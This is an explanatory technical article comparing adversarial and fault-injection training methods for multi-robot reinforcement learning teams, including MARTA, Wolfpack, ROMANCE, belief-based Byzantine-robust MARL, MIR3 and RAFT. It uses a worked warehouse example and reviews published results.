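A small gap between the two returns can mean a weak adversary or a robust team. Engineers can tell which by freezing the team and training a new adversary against it with the same limits, as Ma and colleagues did with their car. If the return falls sharply, the old adversary was weak. This test can also reveal that the old adversary was predictable, as can testing the team under random disturbances smaller than the limit.

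### Is there comparable evidence for teams?

All the evidence for these remedies comes from single machines: one simulated car, simulated pendulums, runners and arms, and simple linear systems. Zhai and colleagues also flew one real quadrotor with their controller, but compared its tracking with a conventional controller's, so the flights don't show that the stability penalty helped. Ma and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work, as do Lee and Lee.

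The closest results for teams come from Phan and colleagues' runs with a single working robot, which the antagonists eventually learned to stall, apparently by overpowering it. However, Phan and colleagues varied the number of antagonists rather than the strength of each one, and they did not test a bonus for restraint, a stability penalty or a cost ratio.

There is also reason to expect teams to be harder to train. Suppose four robots share the correction in the one-step example, each is penalized for its own effort, and there is no adversary. The best plan is for each to correct a fifth of the distance. If all four update at once, each choosing its best response to the others' previous corrections, every round multiplies their deviation from that plan by −1.5. They overshoot and move further from the plan each time, even though they share the same goal. With two robots, the same procedure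 converges. Cycling in a team's training curves may therefore have a cause other than the adversary, which an engineer can check first by repeating the run without it.

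## When, where and in which robots should training faults occur?

Capping the strength of each disturbance doesn't limit how often the adversary may act. RARL's adversary can push at every step, and an antagonist in ARTS or RADAR controls its robot for a whole run. Real robots fail far less often. If four warehouse robots each go eight hours between failures, the team has one failure about every two hours, or one in 7,200 steps at one decision per second. In slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mguni and colleagues object that an adversary that acts all the time makes a team too cautious, because the team spends its training on failures that teach it little.

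Most random faults are harmless, so making the training faults rare and random doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier warehouse example, only 6 of 2,400 possible motor failures blocked the aisle with a heavy crate. Mguni and colleagues' method, MARTA, keeps the faults rare but uses a learning program to choose where they occur.

### How MARTA chooses a fault

MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm) adds two learning programs to the team. The Switcher decides at each step whether a robot fails and which one. The Adversary decides what the failed robot does. In the warehouse, one step of training goes like this:

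1. The four robots' policies each propose an action, and the Adversary proposes a faulty action for each robot.
2. The Switcher looks at the state and outputs either 0, for no fault, or the number of a robot.
3. If it outputs 3, robot 3 carries out its faulty action while the others carry out their own.
4. The team receives a reward $r$. The Switcher receives $-r$, and pays a price $c$ if a robot failed.
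5. The robots, the Adversary and the Switcher all learn from the result.

Over a run, the Switcher therefore tries to maximise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(r_t+c\,I_t)\Big],$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if a robot fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The Adversary comes in two versions. One picks actions at random, like a robot with scrambled software. The other favours the actions that the value estimates rate worst for the team. After training, engineers remove both programs, so the robots need no extra computation in operation.

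The penalty $c$ for each fault makes the Switcher selective. At $c=0$, it loses nothing by causing faults all the time, and Mguni and colleagues note that this brings back the always-active adversary. As $c$ rises, the Switcher gains only from faults whose damage outweighs the penalty. In a simulated road network called Traffic Junction, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave, where one stray car can hold up many others. Mguni and colleagues also prove that training converges in simplified versions of this game.

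### What the price does to plans A and B

The two warehouse plans illustrate how strongly $c$ affects when faults occur. A fault loses the team 8 deliveries under plan A, in which robots carry heavy loads in pairs, and 2 under plan B, in which each robot carries light loads alone. Suppose the Switcher can see which plan the team follows and may break one robot per run, for a penalty of $c$ deliveries. It breaks a robot whenever the team would lose more than $c$ deliveries as a result.

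| Price $c$ | Deliveries under plan A | Deliveries under plan B | What the team chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, with a fault | 5, with a fault | Plan B, for 5 |
| 3 | 2, with a fault | 7, no fault | Plan B, for 7 |
| 9 | 10, no fault | 7, no fault | Plan A, for 10 |

In the middle row, the Switcher attacks the fragile plan and leaves the sturdy one alone, which is the behaviour MARTA is meant to produce. But once the team has settled on plan B, the Switcher stops causing faults. The threat of a fault still determines which plan the robots choose, but they no longer practise recovering from one. In the bottom row, the team chooses the fragile plan and gets no practice either.

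The penalty $c$ also doesn't reflect how likely a fault is. If one run in ten has a failure, plan A is better on average, with 9.2 deliveries against 6.8. The team chooses plan A only if $c$ is above 8, but then the Switcher never breaks anything. No value of $c$ produces what an engineer would probably want here, a team that follows plan A and can respond when a robot fails.

In practice the thresholds are less sharp than in the table. MARTA trains the Switcher with soft actor–critic, a learning algorithm that also rewards unpredictable choices, so the Switcher will sometimes cause a fault even when the penalty outweighs the gain. That gives the team some practice with faults under either plan, but the amount depends on a setting of the learning algorithm, not on how often robots fail.

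### Paying for every step that a fault lasts

The warehouse example penalises the Switcher once per fault, whereas MARTA penalises it at every step while a robot is faulty. MARTA's rule discourages the Switcher from causing lasting faults. Suppose a dead battery loses the team 0.05 deliveries per step for 160 steps, or 8 deliveries in all, and the penalty $c$ is 0.1. The Switcher's total penalty would be 16, so it would not cause this fault. It would cause a single wrong turn that loses two deliveries, because the penalty is only 0.1. The team therefore never trains for a dead battery, even though it does four times as much damage as the wrong turn.

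The published algorithm also keeps its faults short. After each faulty step, the fault ends with a fixed probability, and the Switcher must then choose again. Mguni and colleagues list a range of 0.5 to 0.95 for this probability, so a fault lasts between one and two steps on average unless the Switcher picks the same robot again. Faults this short resemble a loose connector more than a burnt-out motor. To train for lasting failures, engineers could apply the penalty $c$ only when a fault begins and keep the robot broken until the end of the run.

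A fault budget is the alternative to a price. In the variant called MARTA-B, the Switcher starts with an allowance of $n$ faulty steps, and the program adds the remaining number,

$$y_t=n-\sum_{k<t} I_k,$$

to the state that the Switcher sees, so that it can learn to save its faults for the moments that matter. A budget limits the number of faults and pays no attention to how bad each one is. With a budget of one fault, the Switcher breaks a robot under plan A and plan B alike, and the team chooses plan B for 5 deliveries, as at $c=1$.

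Engineers can at least set a budget from maintenance records, which is harder to do for a penalty. If each robot fails once every eight hours on average, a team of four has an average of 0.5 failures per hour. If failed robots return to work quickly and failures are independent, about 9 per cent of one-hour runs have two or more failures, and about 1.4 per cent have three or more. A budget of two failures would therefore cover nearly all runs, but it has to count failures rather than faulty steps.

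### What MARTA's experiments found

Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA in four kinds of simulated task. In Traffic Junction, cars must cross without colliding. In a foraging task, agents of different strengths collect food, and some items need several agents at once. In a pursuit task, several agents chase one evader, and in StarCraft II battles, each agent controls one unit. MARTA works on top of an existing MARL algorithm, which in these tests was either QMIX or VDN. VDN adds up one value per agent.

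At each step of a test run, one agent malfunctioned with probability $p$. In some tests it was always the same agent, and in others chance picked a new one each time. The table gives average final returns over three training runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | Algorithm and agents | Faulty agent | $p$ | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX, 6 | Always the same | 0.1 | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
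| Traffic Junction | VDN, 4 | Changes | 0.1 | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX, 4 | Changes | 0.2 | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN, 4 | Changes | 0.4 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| Pursuit | QMIX, 4 | Always the same | 0.1 | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| StarCraft | QMIX, 3 | Changes | 0.2 | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft | VDN, 3 | Always the same | 0.4 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
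| StarCraft | QMIX, 8 | Changes | 0.2 | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |

MARTA improved the average in every row, which is some evidence that it helps across very different tasks. The size of the gains is harder to interpret. Much of the 44.6 per cent gain in foraging, which the slides present first, reflects how poorly QMIX did without MARTA. VDN without MARTA earned the same 0.94 as QMIX with MARTA, despite facing twice as many faults, so switching from QMIX to VDN would have helped a foraging team as much as adding the Switcher.

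The StarCraft percentages are large because the starting values are small. The benchmark's default maximum return is 20, so a team that goes from 1.14 to 2.45 probably still loses nearly every battle. The starting value of 2.57 is also very uncertain, because it is the average of three training runs and the standard deviation is larger than that average. The gain was much smaller with eight units than with three, which fits Mguni and colleagues' observation that a single failure matters more in a small team.

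The tests don't very directly address the original objection that real faults are rare, because faults are common in them. At $p=0.1$, a run of 50 steps has five faulty steps on average, and only about one run in 200 has none. All the returns in the table come from tests like this, so they can't show whether MARTA's teams are less cautious than others when every robot works. The faults are also brief, so the tests provide little evidence about robots that stay broken.

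### Did choosing the moment make the difference?

The penalty $c$ can explain these gains only if the Switcher was selective in the experiments. It may not have been in the 2025 preprint, because the default was $c=0$. The Switcher could still choose which agent failed, but nothing discouraged it from triggering faults. MARTA's teams in that version also trained on worst-case faults, while the comparison teams trained on random ones, so harder training faults could account for some of the gains regardless of the Switcher's timing.

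In the revised paper, dated February 2026 and bearing the title of the ICML publication, Mguni and colleagues keep the network designs and learning settings the same for MARTA and its baselines unless they state otherwise. But in describing the main experiments, they don't give a default for $c$ or say which type of fault MARTA and the baselines each trained on, so it is unclear whether they changed the comparison or only its description.

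In the pursuit task, Mguni and colleagues isolated the Switcher's effect better by replacing it with a random trigger that broke each agent with equal probability and leaving the rest of MARTA unchanged. The learned Switcher led to much better performance. This is the paper's best evidence that it matters when faults occur and in which agents, although it comes from a single task. The description doesn't make clear whether both versions caused the same number of faults. If they didn't, the random trigger could have done worse simply because it fired too often or too rarely.

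Mguni and colleagues also varied the penalty for causing faults, $c$, in Traffic Junction. The Switcher caused fewer faults as $c$ rose, so the penalty does control how often faults occur. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since a high penalty avoids needless disruption but may leave the team less robust.

In the pursuit task, MARTA did better than M3DDPG, the robust method that assumes a small hostile change in every teammate's action. MARTA was also compared with the Bayesian method of Li and colleagues, in which robots estimate which teammates have failed. The two were about level when the same agent failed in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four kinds of task when any agent could fail at any step of the test. That second condition puts the Bayesian method at a disadvantage, because identifying the failed teammate is of little use if a different one fails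 at the next step. A test in which the failed robot stays broken would be fairer.

### Striking the robots that come to help

MARTA's faults hit one robot at a time, so the rest of the team can respond. If robot 3 stalls with a heavy crate, robot 1 can leave its own round and take the other end. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a team trained this way comes to depend on such help. Their adversary attacks one agent first and then the agents that respond.

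The first victim is chosen at random. For one step, the adversary makes it take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. To identify who would come to help, the program calculates how learning from this attack would change each teammate's preferences between actions, and selects the teammates whose preferences would change most. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different.

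For example, suppose robots 1 and 4 are each equally likely to continue their round or go to robot 3. After the attack, robot 1's probability of going to robot 3 would rise to 90 per cent and robot 4's to 55 per cent. The divergence is 0.51 for robot 1 and 0.005 for robot 4, so the adversary attacks robot 1 next, even if robot 4 is closer. The adversary then forces the selected helpers to take harmful actions for the next few steps.

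A planner decides when to begin. It uses a neural network that predicts how the run will continue, and estimates the total damage from an attack starting now and from one starting at each of the next 19 steps. The chance of attacking now is

$$\frac{e^{D_0/T}}{e^{D_0/T}+e^{D_1/T}+\dots+e^{D_{19}/T}},$$

where $D_0$ is the predicted damage from attacking now and $D_1$ to $D_{19}$ are the damages from waiting. If all 20 are equal, the chance is 5 per cent. If attacking now would do 3 units more damage than attacking at any other step, the chance is 51 per cent at $T=1$ but under 7 per cent at $T=10$. A low $T$ therefore concentrates attacks on the critical moments, and a high one spreads them out.

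Lee and colleagues report that existing robust methods performed badly under the Wolfpack attack, and that teams trained against it were much more robust to it and to other attacks. If failures are independent, though, this training prepares the team for something that almost never happens. When each robot fails once every eight hours on average, the chance that two particular helpers both fail within the next minute is about four in a million. The pattern makes more sense when faults share a cause. If robot 3 has skidded on spilled oil, the robots that come to help will drive onto the same oil. A team that expects shared causes can learn to send one helper and keep the others clear, and Wolfpack training may encourage that.

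An engineer can instead choose the victim at random. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) does this for connected vehicles joining a motorway. It randomly selects a vehicle to have a faulty view and the neighbour that it sees wrongly, and the adversary learns only how large to make the error. Random selection makes the adversary less able to find rare disasters, but it stops the training from concentrating on one vehicle that is no more likely to fail than the rest.

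### Saving faults for the right moment

Early in training, every attack seems to help the adversary. An adversary with a limited number of attacks can therefore easily use them all at the first opportunity and have none left when the robots reach the aisle. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by biasing the adversary toward waiting. Its method, ROMANCE, allows a fixed number of attacks per run. Each attack forces one agent to take the action with the lowest value by that agent's own estimates, so the adversary has to learn only which agent to attack and when.

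The habit takes the form of a reference distribution, which gives attacking a small probability $\delta$ and waiting a probability of $1-\delta$. Training penalises the adversary for departing from it. The adversary's best choice then has probability

$$v(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{Q(x)/\lambda},$$

where $x$ is either "wait" or "attack robot $i$", $Q(x)$ is the long-run value of that choice to the adversary, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the habit. Suppose there are four robots and $\delta=0.05$. Attacking robot 3 starts out 76 times less likely than waiting, and it becomes the likelier choice only when it gains the adversary more than $4.3\lambda$. The habit therefore works much like MARTA's price.

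It also suggests a way around the problem with plans A and B, although Yuan and colleagues don't use it like this. They give every robot the same small probability of attack. An engineer could put in the real failure rates instead. With a very large $\lambda$, faults would then occur at random as often as they do in the warehouse, and with a very small one the adversary would look only for damage. For a failure in one run out of ten, the formula gives:

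| $\lambda$ | Runs with a fault under plan A | Average under A | Runs with a fault under plan B | Average under B | What the team chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 2.0 | 45% | 6.1 | Plan B |
| 4 | 45% | 6.4 | 15% | 6.7 | Plan B |
| 8 | 23% | 8.1 | 12% | 6.8 | Plan A |
| Very large | 10% | 9.2 | 10% | 6.8 | Plan A |

At $\lambda=8$ the team chooses the efficient plan and still practises a failure in almost a quarter of its runs. No value of $c$ achieved both. Someone still has to choose $\lambda$, but unlike $c$, it keeps the failure rate in the calculation.

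### Why one adversary is not enough

However well an adversary picks its moments, a team may learn to beat that adversary and nothing else. Suppose a fault can happen either in the aisle or at the dock, and the team can keep a spare robot in either place or halfway between them. The numbers are deliveries per run:

| | Fault in the aisle | Fault at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Spare robot in the aisle | 8 | 4 |
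| Spare robot at the dock | 4 | 8 |
| Spare robot halfway | 7 | 7 |

If the adversary always causes faults in the aisle, the team learns to keep the spare robot there and makes 8 deliveries. Its training curve looks excellent, but deliveries drop to 4 the first time a fault occurs at the dock. If the adversary keeps learning, it switches to the dock, the team moves the spare robot there, and both may keep alternating between the two places. If the team trains against an equal mix of aisle and dock adversaries, it does best with the spare robot halfway between them, because keeping it at either end would average 6 deliveries.

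The message filter of Xue and colleagues had this weakness because it had learned to stop only one adversary. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as common among methods that train against false observations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues train their teams against an adversary that behaves partly at random. They report that in StarCraft battles and simulated driving, the teams withstood a variety of observation errors and also did well when there were none.

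Another remedy is to train against a population of adversaries. Yuan and colleagues trace the single-robot version of this idea to Vinitsky and co-authors (2020), and note that a single adversary doesn't reliably prepare a robot for changes in its own dynamics. ROMANCE applies the idea to teams.

Adversaries that train against the same team tend to find the same weakness, so adding more of them isn't enough. In the example above, suppose four out of five adversaries strike in the aisle. Keeping the spare robot there averages 7.2 deliveries, compared with 7 for keeping it halfway, so the team still learns to keep it in the aisle, as it would with one adversary. ROMANCE therefore rewards adversaries for differing from one another as well as for doing harm. It measures how much their choices of victim differ at the moments when they attack.

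Yuan and colleagues also worried that the team may forget how to defend against early attackers as the attackers change. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of past attackers, scores each by how much it harms the current team and how much it differs from the others, and draws the team's opponents from it. The team and the attackers take turns training, as in RARL. In the warehouse, an attacker that strikes at the dock could stay in the archive while most new ones strike in the aisle, so the team would keep training against it.

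Yuan and colleagues report that ROMANCE's teams were at least as robust in StarCraft battles as those of other methods, including when the number of attacks differed from training. This is a fairly modest claim, and the gains from Xue and colleagues' growing collection of adversaries were also sometimes small. A population of adversaries probably helps most when the team has several distinct weaknesses, since the extra adversaries have little to find in a task with only one weakness.

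The attackers in ROMANCE's population differ only in which robots they attack and when. Every victim takes the action it rates lowest, and none simply stops. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, instead train a team against several types of adversary without telling the robots which type they face, and report better results than earlier methods under a wide range of attacks. For accidental failures, an engineer could add types that need no training, such as a robot that halts or one that repeats its last command. Both take a few lines of code, whereas a learned population might take a long time to discover either.

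## Can robots be trained to recognise a failure and adapt to it?

Training against many adversaries prepares a team for more kinds of failure, but the team may still learn one cautious strategy and use it whether or not anything has failed. The ARTS protagonists that kept away from every other robot did this. The alternative is a policy that cooperates fully when nothing is wrong and changes its behaviour once a fault becomes apparent.

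Suppose the warehouse team starts with plan A, carrying heavy loads in pairs, and switches to plan B, carrying light loads singly, when it notices that a robot has failed. Assume for simplicity that the robot fails at the start of the run and that changing plans takes no time. With one robot out of action, plan A makes 2 deliveries per run and plan B makes 5. A team that takes a fraction $f$ of the run to notice the failure therefore makes $2f+5(1-f)=5-3f$ deliveries, which is 4.4 when $f=0.2$.

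| | No failure | One failure | Average at $p=0.1$ | Average at $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plan A | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Always plan B | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Plan A, then B after a fifth of the run | 10 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 |

The adaptive team has the best average unless failures occur in more than about 83 per cent of runs, so engineers hardly need to know $p$. The minimum number of parcels it can guarantee now depends on how quickly it detects a failure. A ward that needs at least four parcels is guaranteed them only if the team changes plans within the first third of the run.

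### Holding a belief about each teammate

Robot 1 has to judge from robot 3's behaviour whether it has failed. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05 that robot 3 has failed, and then sees it turning on the spot. Failed robots do this 80 per cent of the time and working ones 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.1}=\frac{0.04}{0.135}\approx0.30.$$

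The probability that robot 3 has failed stays below one half because working robots are so common that they produce most of the odd behaviour. A second, independent observation of odd behaviour raises the probability to 0.77, and a third raises it to 0.96. If robot 3 instead behaves normally the second time, the probability drops to 0.09.

Plans A and B average the same number of deliveries at a probability of 0.5. After the first sighting the probability is 0.30, and the team should continue with plan A, which averages 7.6 deliveries against 6.4 for plan B. After the second sighting it is 0.77, and the team should switch to plan B, which averages 5.5 deliveries against 3.8 for plan A.

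The Byzantine-robust method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 brings this reasoning into MARL. They treat the team's task as a Bayesian game, in which each player is uncertain about the others' "types" and acts on probabilities. A robot's type here is working or failed, and the simulator draws the types before each run. ARTS maximises the team's return over an average draw. Li and colleagues replace that average with what each robot currently believes:

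$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid h)}\Big[\min_{\nu}J_\theta(\pi,\nu)\Big].$$

As before, $\theta$ records which robots have failed and $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. The new part is $h$, the robot's history of observations and actions. Early in a run, the history contains little, so the robot has to hedge. Later it can cooperate closely with teammates that seem to be working and guard against the one that seems to have failed.

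In practice, a robot can't calculate $p(\theta\mid h)$ as robot 1 did, because it would need to know its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues instead train a second neural network to estimate which robot has failed. The simulator supplies the correct answer during training. The network's estimate becomes an extra input to the robot's policy. An adversary controls the failed robot and learns alongside the team, but is updated more often so that the team practises against a nearly fully trained opponent.

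Li and colleagues prove that acting on beliefs does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as planning for the average draw, but only as time goes to infinity. By then, exact Bayesian updates have identified the failed robot. The proof does not cover the first minutes after a failure, when a warehouse team may lose most of its deliveries.

### What the belief-based teams achieved

Li and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated tasks. In the simplest, two players earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another. The others were a foraging task for four players and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They trained each team five times, froze its policies, and trained a new adversary to take over each member in turn.

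In all three tasks, the belief-based teams came close to the highest return possible under attack and did about as well as teams that received the true types. When there were no failures, they matched teams trained in the ordinary way. A version without beliefs but with the same network design and settings did worse under attack, which is good evidence that the beliefs helped.

Li and colleagues also tested the teams with randomly acting teammates, noisy observations, and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all these conditions, the belief-based teams beat the other methods by 5.8 per cent in the two-player game, 5.9 per cent in foraging and 25.5 per cent in StarCraft. They coped with noisy observations without having trained on them, probably because noise harms a team only by changing what its members do.

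None of these experiments tests what happens when a failed robot blocks an aisle. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging task, so a failed player couldn't block the others, and StarCraft's rules stopped the failed unit from attacking its own side.

The training also assumed that failures are common. One member had failed in half the runs, so a working robot in a team of four starts with a one-in-seven chance that any given teammate has failed. One sighting of robot 3 turning on the spot would raise that to 57 per cent, enough to abandon plan A. With the warehouse's prior of 0.05, the same sighting would raise it to only 30 per cent, and the team should carry on. Engineers should therefore set the training prior from maintenance records, because otherwise the robots are likely to treat working teammates as failed too readily.

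### Depending less on every teammate

A team can also become harder to mislead without working out who has failed. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces MIR3, which trains robots in normal operation, with no adversary and no simulated faults. It changes the reward at each step to

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the robots' histories, $a_t$ their actions and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The mutual information $I$ is high when the histories largely determine the actions. Unless it physically gets in the way, a failed teammate can harm robot 1 only through what robot 1 observes, so weakening the link between observation and action limits the damage. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this objective gives a lower bound on performance with and without failed members.

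The crate with two doors illustrates the trade-off. Robot 3 heads for either door with equal probability. Robot 1 sees which door that is, and earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the door robot 3 leaves by. Without a penalty, robot 1 should always follow robot 3. With $\lambda=0.5$ and information measured in bits, it does best by following four times out of five. This lowers robot 1's average reward from 1 to 0.8 when robot 3 is working properly, but raises it from 0 to 0.2 if a fault makes robot 3 always head for one door and leave by the other.

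Robot 1 behaves the same way in both cases, so this is a looser form of cooperation rather than adaptation. The penalty hinders adaptation, because a robot can respond to signs of failure only if its actions depend on what it has seen. In the StarCraft experiments, a $\lambda$ of 0.0005 gave the best balance. Above that, performance collapsed with or without an adversary.

At the right setting, teams trained with MIR3 held up better than those trained with four robust methods, including M3DDPG and ROMAX, against newly trained adversaries in six StarCraft tasks. They lost no performance when every member worked. MIR3 also added little training time. In a task where ten robots have to gather in one place, each round of training took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for ordinary MADDPG and 1.57 to 2.82 for the robust methods. The comparison did not include the belief-based method, so it doesn't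 show whether a team should track failures or depend less on its members.

The researchers then moved the gathering policies directly from the simulator to ten small wheeled robots in an arena two metres square. With learned adversaries controlling some of the robots, MIR3 earned 14.29 per cent more reward on average than the next best method. Robots trained with ordinary MADDPG failed to gather, and under the other methods the adversary lured one or more robots away. A robot that lures others away is a harder test than one that stops, but it is also a different test. A team whose robots pay less attention to each other might be slower to help one that has stopped.

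The MIR3 paper warns that MIR3 may do worse than adversarial training when a task has only a few ways to fail. The warehouse task may be one of these, because blocked aisles cause most of the damage.

### Learning again after the failure

The team can also go back to training once something breaks. Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024), in *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions*, guide this second round of training by changing how much each robot's reward counts:

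$$r_{\text{team}}=\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much robot $j$'s reward counts for robot $i$. In one test, four agents on a grid collected resources and could push one another. After 5,000 training runs, the researchers immobilised one agent and changed the weights so that the others prioritised its reward. The others learned to push it onto the nearest resource, one moving it down a square and another to the right.

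Over ten repetitions, the team's average reward after retraining was 37.0, compared with −1.0 when the agents learned separately and −240.0 with VDN, which uses no such weights. In 60 per cent of the VDN repetitions, the agents got stuck pushing each other or collected resources without helping the immobilised one. Before the malfunction, the team had earned between 22 and 24 with all three methods. The increase to 37 after losing a member is odd, and rewards for pushing may explain it, so comparing the methods with each other is more informative than comparing them with the healthy team.

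A second test used a simulated four-legged ant, with one agent controlling each leg. When one leg stopped working, Findik and colleagues set the weight that the other three agents gave it to zero, the opposite of what they had done on the grid. After another 30,000 runs, the ant walked 12.8 units from its starting point, compared with 13.2 before the malfunction. The distance for the ant trained with MADDPG fell from 13.8 to 11.4.

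In both tests, Findik and colleagues assume that a detector reports when the failure happened and which agent failed, and they decided themselves whether the other agents should help that agent or disregard it. VDN and the separate learners received no such guidance, which accounts for some of the gap. The team would also need thousands of further runs in a simulator to adapt, so the approach suits a robot that will stay broken for days better than a brief disturbance such as a crate stuck in the aisle.

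### Showing the fault only to the critic

Training can use knowledge of a fault that the robot itself never receives. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) applies a version of this approach, called RAFT, to a single simulated robot rather than a team. The robot is a floating platform with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, and it must reach a point and stay within five centimetres of it for 50 steps.

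In each training run, up to four randomly chosen thrusters lose power, die or stick open. If the policy asks thruster $i$ for $u_i$, the thruster delivers

$$s_i u_i+\delta_i.$$

A dead thruster has $s_i=0$ and $\delta_i=0$. One that sticks open has a positive $\delta_i$, so it pushes even when the policy commands no thrust. The critic receives all the values of $s$ and $\delta$, while the policy receives only the usual information about position, orientation and speed.

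Giving the critic information about the faults helps because training compares each result with the critic's prediction. Suppose healthy runs typically score 10, runs with four failed thrusters typically score 4, and the two are equally common. Without fault information, the critic predicts 7 for both. If the robot handles four failed thrusters unusually well and scores 5, training treats its actions as 2 worse than predicted. With fault information, the critic predicts 4, and training treats the same actions as 1 better. The errors from missing fault information average out over many runs, but they make learning much noisier.

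With four failed thrusters, the success rates were:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 4.8% |
| Trained on faults with memory, uninformed critic | At most 4.0% |
| Trained on faults without memory, informed critic | 66.4% |
| RAFT: trained on faults with memory, informed critic | 70.2% |
| Receives the true faults as an input | 82.4% |

Memory added only 3.8 percentage points, so RAFT gains little from gathering evidence about the fault over time. When the thrusters failed mid-run, success dropped by 5.5 points with memory and 5.4 without it. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez conclude that the tolerance comes from the policy's fixed weights rather than from a running estimate of what has broken. A policy without memory can still compensate by correcting the drift it observes. In this respect, RAFT is closer to a single policy that works under many faults than to the belief-based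 teams.

The gap between RAFT and the policy that receives the faults as input suggests how much perfect recognition would help. The gap was small with four weakened thrusters (96.2 against 98.8 per cent) but large with four dead ones (52.2 against 80.1 per cent).

Surprisingly, training with faults brought no benefit without an informed critic. I would not expect such a stark result on every robot.

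In the warehouse, engineers could give the critic the true state of robot 3's motor in the same way, since centralised training allows it. But while the platform can detect its own faults as drift, robot 1 can't detect robot 3's faults directly. Robot 1 has to observe that robot 3 has stopped and remember this after turning a corner, so memory would probably matter more in a team.

### When are random faults enough?

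RAFT needed no adversary because random faults covered its fault model well. There are 5,670 ways to pick four of the eight thrusters and assign one of three kinds of fault to each. Training lasted about 500 million steps, or 1.25 million runs of 400 steps, and roughly a fifth of those runs had four faults. If the kinds of fault were equally common, each combination would have come up about 44 times.

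Random faults work less well when the harm depends on the exact size and timing of an error. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* compares the two kinds of training directly. Four simulated vehicles merge onto a motorway while one of them misjudges a neighbour's position and speed. The errors in training were either random or chosen by a learned adversary, and the policies then faced both random errors and a new adversary trained to beat them:

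| Errors in training | Return under random errors | Return under a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.14 | −5.72 |
| Chosen by an adversary | −0.63 | −1.63 |

The second row comes from the best of six training runs and the first apparently doesn't, so the comparison favours adversarial training. Even so, random training did slightly better under random errors. Its large loss against the new adversary came mainly from delay, with the vehicles taking 18.9 steps to get through instead of 17.5. Collisions barely changed, from 12.9 to 13.3 per cent.

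Both policies in the table had a built-in fault detector, so a detector alone did not protect the vehicles against a new adversary. A policy that had trained against an adversary but had no detector scored −2.32 in the same test, also in its best training run. That score is much closer to −1.63 than to −5.72.

In the pursuit experiment of Mguni and colleagues, a learned Switcher did better than a random trigger, which also supports choosing faults over drawing them at random. Neither study shows that real accidents resemble the chosen faults. A failing sensor doesn't produce the most harmful error at every moment, so −5.72 probably overstates the danger from accidents.

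Fast simulation weakens the argument that random faults are too rare to learn from. The disastrous motor failure in the aisle happens once in 400 runs, so a team that trained for 1.25 million runs would meet it about 3,000 times. But those runs would still carry only 1/400 of the weight in the average. If the blocked aisle loses eight deliveries, preventing it saves an average of 0.02 deliveries per run, and the team will learn not to take precautions that lose more than that. This is right for an operator who wants the highest average. An adversary is useful to an operator who can't accept the bad run, or whose simulator is too slow to produce it often.

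### How adapting can go wrong

A gradual fault is hard for a team to notice at first. In the merging study, when one vehicle suddenly saw its neighbour six metres ahead of its true position, the detector raised the alarm at once. When the error instead grew by one metre per step, the neighbour at first seemed to be speeding up, and the detector raised the alarm only three steps after the error began, when the error had reached four metres.

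Earlier evidence that a robot works can also delay detection of its failure. Suppose robot 3 behaves normally in ten sightings and then fails. If robot 1 assumes that failures happen only at the start of a run, it will be almost certain after those ten sightings that robot 3 works. It will then need nine suspicious sightings to judge a failure more likely than not, whereas two would have been enough at the start of the run. If its calculation instead allows a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure at every step, it will need five. Li and colleagues fixed the failed member at the start of each training run, so their belief network may have learned to be similarly slow to recognise a failure after normal behaviour. This may partly explain why their method did worse than MARTA when the faulty agent changed during a run.

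As failures become rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. The merging detector made 69,456 judgements, missed 412 faults and raised 37 false alarms in a test where faults were present in 14 per cent of judgements. If faults were present in one judgement in 10,000, the same error rates would produce about seven alarms per 10,000 judgements, and six of them would be false.

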